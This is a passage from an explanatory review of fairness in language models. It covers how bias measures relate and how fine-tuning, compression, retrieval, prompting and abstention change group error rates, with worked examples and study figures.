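Sivakumar and colleagues also suggest model type as an explanation, since most of the negative results came from models that fill in masked words. The comparison of 19 models included both types and found weak correlations, but it did not report results for each type separately. None of these studies tested both types with the same task, measure and method of adaptation, so the effect of model type alone is unknown.

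*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* tested the choice of measure more directly. One of its intrinsic measures used pleasant and unpleasant words, while the task measured toxicity. Switching to toxic and non-toxic words raised the correlation with toxicity in generated text from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender and from 0.19 to 0.56 for religion, but left it at 0.41 for race. Many of the correlations with other tasks remained insignificant. Mismatched measures can therefore hide a relationship, but they don't explain all the weak results.

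The studies also correlate different things, so both can be right. Sivakumar's correlations compare occupations within one model, whereas the comparison of 19 models tests whether models with less intrinsic bias also have less extrinsic bias. For example, Llama 3 8B had a larger accuracy gap than Falcon in the intrinsic test (27.7 points against 19.2) but a smaller one when prompted without examples (6.9 against 11.0), even though each model's pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. A developer who chose Falcon for its lower intrinsic bias would therefore have had the larger gap in use.

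Bias also depends on the task. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared standard bias tests with more realistic uses, including writing longer texts. It found that the biases in different realistic uses were largely uncorrelated with each other, so no single intrinsic score could predict them all well.

Finally, a model's stereotype about a group doesn't necessarily affect people in that group when they use the model. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) describes an imaginary program that classifies messages as positive, negative or neutral. Southerners use "northern" as an insult, and northerners never use the word. The program learns that "northern" is negative, which is a bias against northerners. Removing this association makes the program less accurate on southerners' messages and no more accurate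 on northerners' messages. It would help northerners only if they used the word themselves, and differently from everyone else.

Cabello and colleagues also found no correlation between the two kinds of measure in widely used models. Weakening a model's stereotypes about Black Americans, for example, might make its writing about them fairer without helping it understand a question in African American English. The debiasing that helped with tweets in Jin's experiment targeted the dialect itself.

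## What does fine-tuning do to total error and to the gaps between groups?

Fine-tuning that trains only a small share of a model's parameters usually leaves gaps between groups about as large as fine-tuning that trains all of them. Methods designed to make models more robust can do better. One cut BART's nationality errors by about two thirds. Another lowered the error rate of the worst-served group from 62% to 13% in a task with photographs, but raised total error. Compression, which makes a finished model smaller, tends to add errors and can widen or narrow a gap.

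### Training few parameters

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the small added matrices correct the output of the model's own. If W is one of the model's matrices, with d rows and k columns, and x is its input, the adapted model computes

output = W x + B A x,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B, and the rank r is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

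Training fewer parameters limits how closely a model can fit its fine-tuning data, and this might hurt small groups most. Researchers had already found that pruning, which deletes parameters, can preserve overall accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether LoRA has the same side effect. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech against different groups, such as Buddhists and Christians. They also trained two image models to judge age or gender from photographs of faces.

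LoRA and full fine-tuning had about the same total accuracy, accuracy for the worst-served group, and gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups. There were exceptions, but they were not consistent. For example, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning at judging the ages of Black people with the weaker image model, but not with the stronger one. Changing LoRA's rank made little difference to fairness. Ding and colleagues report absolute gaps but not ratios of error rates.

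These results look less favourable to light fine-tuning than those for BART, where adapters produced half as many nationality errors as full fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues tested their classifiers on held-out examples from the training dataset, while BART was tested on altered biographies unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. Light fine-tuning may matter more when the test examples are unfamiliar.

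In Ding's translation experiment, the fine-tuning data had a larger effect than the fine-tuning method. Turkish has no gendered pronouns, so a model translating into English has to choose between "he" and "she". After fine-tuning on balanced examples, the models used stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pronouns about equally often with either method. After fine-tuning on stereotyped examples, they mostly used stereotyped pronouns, although Llama 2 did so less with LoRA than with the other method.

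Another of their experiments shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. The researchers asked models to guess the gender of the people who wrote 50,000 gender-neutral Yelp reviews. When they posed this as a yes-or-no question, with "yes" meaning a man, the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 answered "yes" for more than 99% of reviews, and the LoRA version answered "no" for 99%. The answers did not change when "yes" meant a woman, so the gap reflected each model's tendency to answer with one word rather than a difference in gender bias.

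In a newer comparison, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations, and tested 235 of the resulting models on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias. Besides LoRA, they used IA³, which learns numbers that scale some of the model's internal signals, and two methods that learn artificial tokens to place before the input. On questions whose correct answer is "unknown", a quarter of the fine-tuned models lost 13 percentage points of accuracy or more. IA³ caused no significant decline, and LoRA did less damage than the artificial tokens. Fine-tuning on programming exercises also lowered accuracy on these questions, so the losses don't require biased training text.

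Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. Little can be concluded about gaps between groups, however, because each category pools all the groups in it. For example, we cannot tell which nationalities the extra errors concern. Taraghi and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point and not with a fully fine-tuned version, so full fine-tuning might have done as much harm or more.

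### Training on disturbed inputs

AdvSumm, the method that Gupta and colleagues tested on the nationality biographies, trains a summariser to write the same summary when its view of the article changes slightly. The part of the model that reads the article, the encoder, turns it into lists of numbers. AdvSumm works out how a small change to each number would affect the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the reference summary. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that makes the loss larger:

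disturbed number = original number + ε × (sign of the loss's slope).

If ε is 0.01, the numbers 0.50 and −0.20, with slopes of 3 and −7, become 0.51 and −0.21. The model then trains on the changed numbers with the same reference summary. Unlike counterfactual data augmentation, the method needs no list of names or group words.

Gupta and colleagues compared AdvSumm with ordinary fine-tuning. For BART they also tried back-translation, which adds copies of the training articles that software has translated into German and back. They give the error rates, from which the gaps and ratios follow:

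| | BART, ordinary | BART, back-translation | BART, AdvSumm | Flan-T5, ordinary | Flan-T5, AdvSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian names | 13.41% | 8.69% | 4.42% | 2.39% | 2.33% |
| European names | 7.55% | 4.75% | 1.96% | 0.57% | 0.38% |
| African names | 0.92% | 1.32% | 0.27% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| Names from the Americas | 0.84% | 1.08% | 0.40% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Absolute gap, Asia minus Americas | 12.6 points | 7.6 points | 4.0 points | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
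| Ratio, Asia to Americas | 16 | 8.0 | 11 | 80 | 117 |
| ROUGE-1 (overlap with reference summaries) | 43.5 | 41.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 37.9 |

AdvSumm lowered BART's error rate for every region, by 67% for Asian names and 52% for names from the Americas, so both the gap and the ratio between those two groups fell. The rarity of errors does not explain this improvement. Under Scanlan's bell-curve assumption, when the rate for names from the Americas fell from 0.84% to 0.40%, the rate for Asian names should have fallen only to about 8.6%, but it fell to 4.42%. However, the ratio between the worst- and best-served regions stayed at about 16, because African names replaced names from the Americas as the best served, while Asian names remained the worst served.

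Some combinations of countries got slightly worse, and Gupta and colleagues mention Britain with Japan and Vietnam with the United States. With Flan-T5, AdvSumm barely changed the total, and the rate for African names rose from 0.06% to 0.16%, or from roughly 9 errors to 25 in about 15,000 summaries.

The method lowers ROUGE-1 by between two and three and a half points. It is also unclear why it works. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model trained this way is less sensitive to small changes, such as a different name, but the training disturbs the whole article, not names in particular. They did not measure how much the summaries copied from the article, even though BART's nationality errors had depended partly on copying.

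### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the parameters θ that minimise the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ),

where L₁ is the average loss on the training examples of group 1, and so on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to do this. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and alternates between two steps. It increases the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the model's parameters using the new weights.

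Suppose group A makes up 95% of the data and has a loss of 0.2, while group B makes up 5% and has a loss of 0.8. Both weights start at 0.5. The algorithm multiplies each weight by e raised to the step size times the group's loss. With a step size of 0.5, A's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and B's becomes 0.5 × e^0.4 = 0.746. Dividing both by their sum gives weights of 0.426 for A and 0.574 for B.

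Suppose that raising one parameter increases A's loss at a rate of 0.4 and reduces B's at a rate of 0.6. Ordinary training weights these slopes by the groups' sizes, which gives 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.35. Raising the parameter would therefore increase the average loss, so training lowers it, which helps A and harms B. Group DRO weights the slopes by 0.426 and 0.574, which gives 0.426 × 0.4 − 0.574 × 0.6 = −0.174, so it raises the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, B's loss falls from 0.800 to about 0.790 and A's rises from 0.200 to about 0.207. The average loss over everyone rises from 0.230 to 0.236.

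The algorithm needs a group label for every training example to compute these weights, although the finished model doesn't need the labels. To reduce the nationality errors, the developer would also need a group of people whose names suggest a different country from the one in the text, and ordinary news articles contain few such people. Grouping people only by the origin of their names would not be enough, because guessing from the name is usually right.

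Group DRO also fails if the model can memorise its training data. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, including those from the smallest group. The largest group loss is then almost zero too, so the method has nothing left to improve, even if the model does badly on new examples from the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularisation to limit how closely the model fits its training data, either by adding a large penalty on parameter size or by stopping training early.

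They tested this on several tasks. In one, an image model judged whether celebrities had blond or dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. In another, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in that training data, so sentence pairs that break the pattern are difficult. The error rates on new examples were:

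| Task and regularisation | Total, ordinary training | Total, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, standard | 5.2% | 5.3% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty | 4.2% | 6.5% | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| Sentence pairs, standard | 17.5% | 18.0% | 34.3% | 33.6% |
| Sentence pairs, early stopping | 17.2% | 18.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

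With strong regularisation, group DRO greatly reduced worst-group error while total error rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points. On sentence pairs, the gap between the worst group's error rate and the total error rate fell from 16.8 points to 3.7, and the ratio between them fell from 2.0 to 1.2. Because total error rose, some groups must have got worse results, which accounts for a small part of the narrowing.

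Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight is simpler, but it did not work reliably. On sentence pairs, it produced a worst-group error of 35.2%, slightly above the 33.6% from ordinary training in the same comparison. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the model fit the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by shifting weight during training toward any group that starts to do worse than the others.

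Later researchers have applied the idea to newer language models, though not always with groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by the kind of demographic term they contain, so sentences with gendered terms form one group and sentences with religious terms another. Equal losses for those two groups would not imply equal losses for women and men, since sentences about both belong to the gender group.

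### Retraining the last layer

An approach that takes less compute is to train the whole model in the ordinary way, then retrain only its last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed this because an ordinarily trained model has often already learned the relevant features, and only the weights it gives them are wrong.

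A classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies might detect both mentions of operations and the word "she" in its earlier layers, then combine these signals into a score for "surgeon" in its last layer. If most surgeons in the training data are men, the last layer learns to lower that score when it detects "she". In a balanced dataset, with as many women as men among the surgeons and among everyone else, "she" doesn't help to predict the occupation, so retraining the last layer on that data should shrink the word's weight. The BART experiment also tuned only a last layer, but on ordinary news data, so it did not test this method.

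The balanced examples should be new to the model. The 2022 study got significantly better results with held-out examples than with reused training data, probably because the model already fits its training examples, including the unusual ones, so they are little help in identifying which signals it relies on too much.

Last-layer retraining has limits even in classification. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to misleading correlations. If the earlier layers mix the useful signal with the misleading one, the last layer may not be able to separate them. Like group DRO, the method needs group labels, though only for the small balanced dataset.

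### Compressing the model

Developers often compress a model after training so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The most common method, quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round the parameters heavily.

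In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) compressed four models in seven ways. The 8-bit versions were about as accurate as the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Results at 4 bits were mixed, and at 3 bits the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.1% to 42.6%.

Higher total accuracy did not always come with less stereotyping. One 4-bit method, AWQ, raised Llama's MMLU accuracy slightly, to 64.8%, but the model's tendency to give stereotyped answers to unanswerable BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 7.0 on a scale where 0 means no bias. Another, SmoothQuant, cut accuracy to 47.5% and the bias score to 2.3. Stereotype scores based on sentence probabilities usually moved towards neutral as compression got stronger. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute this to the models' growing uncertainty about all sentences, stereotyped or not, and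 don't consider the models less biased.

There is less evidence on group error rates. In the pronoun task WinoBias, the accuracy gap between male and female pronouns generally changed by less than 3 points, while the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences tended to grow. The study reports differences in accuracy but not ratios of error rates. It also excluded empty answers and refusals, which became more common after compression, so the results omit any group difference in those failures.

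*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) examined individual answers from 50 compressed models. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall bias score did not change significantly. The answers that changed were mostly ones the models had given with low confidence before compression. Compression to 4 bits significantly changed 9% to 13% of the overall bias scores, depending on the method, compared with 2% at 8 bits. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

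The effects differed between groups. On BBQ, the share of biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 14B, and the share about men rose by 18.6 points in a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. These are different models, although Hua and colleagues describe the result as a spread of up to 33 points within the same model. Averaged over the compressed versions of the 14B model, the changes were −10.3 and +7 points, and over all models they were only −1.1 and +1.6. With so many models and groups, the largest changes will also be partly due to chance.

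These swings probably reflect changes in whether the models' wrong answers matched a stereotype, so they aren't changes in error rates either. All the BBQ questions in this test were unanswerable, and the models gave the correct answer, "unknown", almost no probability. This suggests that nearly all their answers were wrong both before and after compression.

The clearest error rates by group come from speech recognition. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compressed versions of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and counted wrong words. When they pruned half the parameters of a large version, the error rate rose by 7.9 percentage points for Black American speakers and by 0.4 for Asian American speakers. By their figures, the gap between these groups grew from about 6.7 to 14.2 points, and the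 ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates rose by 58%. At five seconds per correction, the gap meant an extra 64 seconds of work for each minute of speech, up from 30 before pruning.

Quantising the same large model had much smaller effects. But in the smallest version of Whisper, 4-bit quantisation caused more transcripts to turn into long repetitions, especially for some West African accents. Among 648 recordings of speakers with a Yoruba accent, the share of these transcripts rose from 1.2% to 6.3%. Whisper turns speech into text, so these figures don't apply directly to chatbots, but they show that compression can harm some groups more than others.

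### When a smaller gap is levelling down

The ratio alone would make back-translation look fairer than AdvSumm, since it brought the ratio for BART down to 8.0 instead of 11. Yet AdvSumm had lower error rates for all four regions. Back-translation owes part of its better ratio to extra errors for names from the Americas, which is levelling down. Listing the change for each group makes this visible:

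| Change to the model | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSumm on BART (Asian names; names from the Americas) | −9.0 points | −0.4 points | −8.6 points | 16 to 11 |
| Back-translation on BART (same groups) | −4.7 points | +0.2 points | −5.0 points | 16 to 8.0 |
| 4-bit quantisation of a small Whisper model (African accents; Canadian accents) | +2.9 points | +2.7 points | +0.2 points | 2.6 to 2.3 |

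How much of the narrowing is levelling down depends on how the gap is measured. With back-translation, the error rate for names from the Americas rises by 0.24 points. This accounts for only 5% of the fall in the absolute gap but 37% of the fall in the ratio on a logarithmic scale, because 0.24 points is a large increase on a rate of 0.84%.

In the Whisper example, both groups got worse transcripts. The ratio between their error rates improved only because the error rate rose more for Canadian accents (28%) than for African ones (12%). Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also reduced the ratio between the worst- and best-served groups in 21 of 27 comparisons, but total error rose in all 27. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a relative improvement.

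Such a trade can still be worthwhile. A compressed model may be the only one that runs on someone's phone, and Ginjala and colleagues point out that withholding it would disadvantage the same speakers. But the benefit is then wider access, and a developer should not present the smaller ratio as a gain in fairness. Anyone reporting a smaller gap should also report the error rates and a measure of quality, because a bias score can look best when the output is useless. When Gupta and colleagues made AdvSumm's disturbance ten times stronger in a test of political slant, the measured slant fell by almost half, but ROUGE-1 fell from 41.1 to 14.5.

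### From fixed answers to open-ended text

Several of these methods lower error rates, but researchers have seldom shown that the remaining errors fall evenly on groups when a model writes freely. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have worked on classification, and most of the evidence on LoRA and quantisation comes from classification or multiple-choice questions. Applying such methods to summaries is not simple, because a summary's loss is an average over all its words, and the nationality may be only one word in twenty. A group's loss can therefore be low even if the model often gets the nationality wrong, and a method that equalises losses might not correct this.

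AdvSumm is the main exception, because Gupta and colleagues counted errors in written summaries. It removed about two thirds of BART's nationality errors, but assuming every country contributed the same number of names, the share of these errors that fell on Asian names rose slightly, from about 60% to 64%. The count covers only nationality errors. In a separate test on political news, a model trained with AdvSumm added three wounded people to its summary of a Texas church shooting whom the article did not mention.

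## What do prompting, retrieval and abstention do to the gaps?

Developers can change a model's answers without changing its parameters, by rewording the prompt, supplying documents or withholding uncertain answers. None of these reliably narrows the gaps between groups, and each can reduce total errors while widening a gap. The most consistent improvement came from a method that removes irrelevant details about the user before the model answers. It made three models' results vary less from user to user, and it barely reduced accuracy in the one model where accuracy was checked. Retrieval should help most with rare facts, but the search software also tends to miss rare names. Abstention lowers the error rate among the answers a model gives, but the model may withhold more answers from the groups that already get the most errors.

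### Web search and step-by-step prompts in medicine

In their tests on medical tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared step-by-step prompting, low-rank adaptation and an agent that searches the web. One test used 175 questions from US medical licensing exams, each about a patient of a particular racial or ethnic group. The agent was GPT-4 with access to Google. It searched for guidelines relevant to the question, wrote a short guide from the top ten results and then answered. The error rates were:

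| | Black patients | Asian patients | Hispanic patients | White patients | Total | Largest gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 38% | 40% | 32% | 16% | 31.4% | 24 points | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, web search | 14% | 14% | 12% | 12% | 13.1% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 40% | 44% | 48% | 34% | 40.6% | 14 points | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 14% | 38% | 48% | 24% | 28.6% | 34 points | 3.4 |

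Web search lowered the error rate for every group and almost closed the gap. Fine-tuning Llama also lowered total error without making any group worse off, but it more than doubled the gap. The error rate fell by 26 points for Black patients but did not change for Hispanic patients.

The percentages are consistent with a test that had 25 questions about Hispanic patients and 50 about each of the other groups, so one answer would change the rate by 4 points for Hispanic patients and 2 points for the others. The groups also had different questions, and those about white patients may have been easier. Zhou and colleagues suspect that web search worked well because many exam questions test memorised facts. The questions are public, so the searches may also have found some of the answers.

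Search did worse with real hospital records. When GPT-4 used a patient's notes to predict whether the patient would die within a year, web search raised its error rate from 23.0% to 33.3%. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 had correctly identified survivors 3.5 percentage points less often among Black patients than among white patients, but with search it did so 2.4 points more often. The gap therefore shrank slightly while total errors rose by almost half. The test had only 500 patients, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. In another task, the search agent found current guidelines on schizophrenia but mistook ordinary repetition in speech for a symptom, and misdiagnosed a person who had bipolar disorder.

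In the same benchmark, Llama 3, prompted step by step, diagnosed schizophrenia in every participant in the psychiatric interviews, including the healthy ones. The gap between groups was exactly zero, but this has no value because everyone received the same diagnosis.

### An instruction to be fair

A prompt can also narrow a gap by lowering accuracy where it was higher. In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing prompts on BBQ. Besides its unanswerable questions, BBQ has questions whose answers are in the text, and these answers may match or contradict a stereotype. In one that contradicts a stereotype, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a taxi with an app, and the text states that the grandson is struggling.

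Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt, an instruction to avoid bias, and their own multi-persona method. In their method, the model answers as a member of each of the two groups, here young and old people, and as a member of the general public. It then rereads and revises all three answers over several rounds, drops the personas, and gives a final answer. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between questions whose answer matches a stereotype and questions whose answer contradicts one.

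| Model and prompt | Errors when the text gives the answer | Gap | Errors when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary | 13.3% | 2.1 points | 8.1% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 23.3% | 1.0 points | 10.2% |
| Multi-persona | 12.9% | 0.7 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 10.1% | 7.1 points | 40.0% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 11.9% | 8.5 points | 37.8% |
| Multi-persona | 12.4% | 8.8 points | 9.5% |

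On the larger model, the instruction halved the gap but added ten points of error, so answers to both kinds of question got worse. The multi-persona method avoided this but needed at least ten calls to the model per question instead of one. On the smaller model, it greatly reduced unfounded guesses but increased both the errors and the gap on questions that the text answers. Chen and colleagues' headline averages hide these increases because they combine the two kinds of question.

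### Why retrieval may miss the people who need it most

A model may need to see a fact dozens of times in training to learn it, but one document in the prompt can be enough for it to answer a question about that fact. Retrieval should therefore help most with facts that rarely appear in training data, and with groups of people whom those facts describe. It works only if the collection contains the right document and the retrieval system finds it.

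Retrieval from a small collection can fail completely on rare facts. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) used 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. On ordinary questions, one search method found a useful passage among its top five results 16.3% of the time. No method found one for any of the 500 questions about rare facts. Even a small sample may contain a well-known fact because many articles repeat it, but a rare fact may appear in only one article.

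Even if the document is there, the search can miss it. Many current systems use a dense retriever, which turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages most similar to the question. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), this compression preserves general meaning but can lose exact names. If the question is where an obscure chemist was born, the retriever may capture that the answer is a place but still return a passage about someone else. It works well for names that were common in its pre-training text but quickly gets worse for rare ones. Keyword search, which looks for the exact words, does better on some types of question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) also cites evidence that supplying outside knowledge about the people and things in a question improves retrieval for the less common ones.

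Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured these blind spots for a large random sample of subjects with Wikipedia pages. They used related subjects as queries. For a church in the Romanesque style, for instance, one query is the opening paragraph of the article on Romanesque architecture. The retriever ranks the church among 800 candidates, and the others have no direct link to the query. Each subject then gets a score:

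retrieval probability score = queries that place the subject in the top 50 / all queries for that subject.

Contriever, a widely used retriever, averaged only about 0.11, while random ranking would score about 0.06. The misses are also systematic, in that a simple program could predict a subject's score from the list of numbers the retriever uses to represent it. Across the eight retrievers tested, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78.

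Taghavi and colleagues use these predictions to improve a document collection before anyone searches it. Their software flags the names in each document that have a predicted score below 0.3. It looks up each flagged name in Wikipedia by keyword, appends an introductory paragraph to a copy of the document, and stores the copy beside the original. On three benchmarks, this raised a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 1.7 to 6.8 points out of 100. But with one retriever, the software flagged 95% of the names in one benchmark, which almost triples the collection at two extra copies per name.

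The study does not break down its scores by popularity or by group of people, so we can only infer how its results apply to group disparities. It covers only subjects with an English Wikipedia page, and the repair depends on Wikipedia having a paragraph to add, so people missing from Wikipedia would gain little.

### What retrieval does to group gaps

Retrieval can improve average quality and still widen gaps between groups. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write Wikipedia articles from their titles, with and without ten retrieved examples. They scored each article by its overlap with the real one and sorted the topics into four groups by popularity. For geography articles, retrieval widened the gap between the best- and worst-scoring groups from 5.7 points to about 15 for Llama, and from 8.3 to between 17 and 21 for Gemma.

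Popularity may explain only part of this. Dehghan and McDonald also grouped the topics alphabetically, which should not affect quality. The gap between these groups grew too, from 3.6 points to 7–8.4 for Llama and from 4.0 to 8.9–12.4 for Gemma. There were only 144 geography topics, so some of the growth is probably noise.

When the models wrote titles for existing articles, retrieval often narrowed the popularity gap. Gemma's gap on geography fell from 24.8 points to between 9.6 and 13.9. The articles already contained the facts, so the retrieved examples probably helped mainly by showing what a title looks like.

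Retrieval systems can also favour men on some topics and women on others. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B questions with several correct answers and offered it a man and a woman who both qualified, so the right reply was "both". On questions about actors and filmmakers, the share of replies that named only the man was 2.1 points higher than the share that named only the woman, while other topics favoured women. Across nine topics the differences almost cancelled out, although their average size, ignoring direction, was 1.7 points.

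Park and colleagues corrected each topic separately by retraining the reranker, the component that chooses which of 30 retrieved documents the model reads. They showed the model one document at a time to see whom it would name. They then trained the reranker to prefer documents that led the model to name someone of the gender the system had neglected on that topic. The average difference fell from 1.69 to 0.83 points. A single reranker for all topics did not help, because it shifted most topics in the same direction. Giving the model equal numbers of documents about men and women did not help either, although it did on a second dataset.

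Accuracy stayed at about 55% throughout. The method made a small imbalance smaller and left the total number of errors almost unchanged.

Irrelevant details in a question can change what the retriever finds. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) added demographic cues to questions, and 28.5% of these changes led to what the study counts as a fairness violation in the retrieved content. Cues about race had the largest effect. Retrieving different documents does not necessarily make the answer wrong, and the effect on answers varies between models. In *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025), an unfairness score for Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.02 without retrieval to 0.17 with one retriever and 0.43 with another, while the score for Mistral 7B stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 with or without it.

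The order of the documents also matters. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the skew of an answer is roughly a weighted sum of the documents' skews, with weights that depend on each document's position and on the model. Their method chooses documents by balancing relevance against the skew this sum predicts.

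### The same answer whoever asks

Some gaps arise because the model answers a question less accurately when the user mentions an identity. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8 percentage points across 18 identities, such as "PhD", "Muslim" and "unemployed". Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal activations could tell true answers from false ones with 86% to 87% accuracy for every identity. The researchers conclude that the identity changes which answer the model gives but not the knowledge it encodes.

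Their method has three steps:

1. Software finds explicit mentions of education, religion, race, career, age or gender. A language model then judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer.
2. A language model rewrites the question without the irrelevant mentions, and the main model answers the new version.
3. Optionally, the model adapts the style of the answer to the user. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer instead.

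For example, when a high school student asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the rewritten question omits the mention of the student and keeps "Jewish".

To measure the remaining differences, Zhang and colleagues took the average distance between the score for each identity and the mean over all 18. With the first two steps, this variation changed as follows, in points out of 100:

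| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss 20B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 to 0.15 | 1.50 to 0.35 | 0.86 to 0.24 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.35 to 0.17 | 4.48 to 0.25 | 0.52 to 0.20 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.40 to 0.11 | 0.65 to 0.17 | 0.47 to 0.13 |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 0.38 to 0.18 | 0.83 to 0.33 | 0.41 to 0.20 |

Variation fell in all twelve cases. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 77%, though the average of the twelve reductions is about 69%. Accuracy did not fall. Llama answered 80.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly with the method and 80.3% when the prompt mentioned no identity. The method therefore brings users close to the accuracy an anonymous user gets, rather than equalising them by making answers worse. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was less reliable, and on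 harmful requests it increased variation by 32%.

There is little evidence from 2026 on whether reasoning models treat groups more evenly, but these results provide some. Both gpt-oss and Qwen3 reason at length before answering, yet gpt-oss varied more than Llama on all four tests without the method, and Qwen3 varied more than Llama on three. The models differ in size and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A better test would run one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

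The method needs several extra model calls per question, and its judgments of relevance are sometimes wrong. In a manual check of 500 rewritten questions, people agreed with 98.8% of them. One mistake turned a question about what it means when a woman has short hair into a question about a person. The method also removes only what users state outright, so it would leave dialect or broken English in place, and either can lower accuracy by itself.

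Some answers should depend on who is asking. A pregnant user who asks which painkiller to take may need different advice from other users, and a teenager may want a simpler explanation than a specialist. The relevance check is meant to preserve details such as the pregnancy, and the optional third step allows the explanation to be adapted to the reader. Zhang and colleagues tested that step by adapting answers for high school students and people with PhDs. The answers differed substantially in reading level, but their accuracy varied little. A prompt that simply asked for a suitable style increased the variation in accuracy on two of three tests.

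Style is easiest to separate from content when a question has one right answer. In open-ended advice, a simpler explanation may omit a caveat or an option that a more educated user would receive. A check on meaning must distinguish omissions that matter from those that don't, and the tests with fixed answers don't measure how well it does this.

### Answering only when confident

A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer. It estimates its confidence, for instance from the probability the model gave its chosen option, and answers only if that confidence exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer answers and a lower error rate among them.

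Suppose that a system receives 1,000 questions about each of two groups, and that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well for group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if it answers everything | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 15% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Correct answers withheld | 40 | 220 | 260 |
| Errors among the answers given | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 120 of 700 (17.1%) | 10% |

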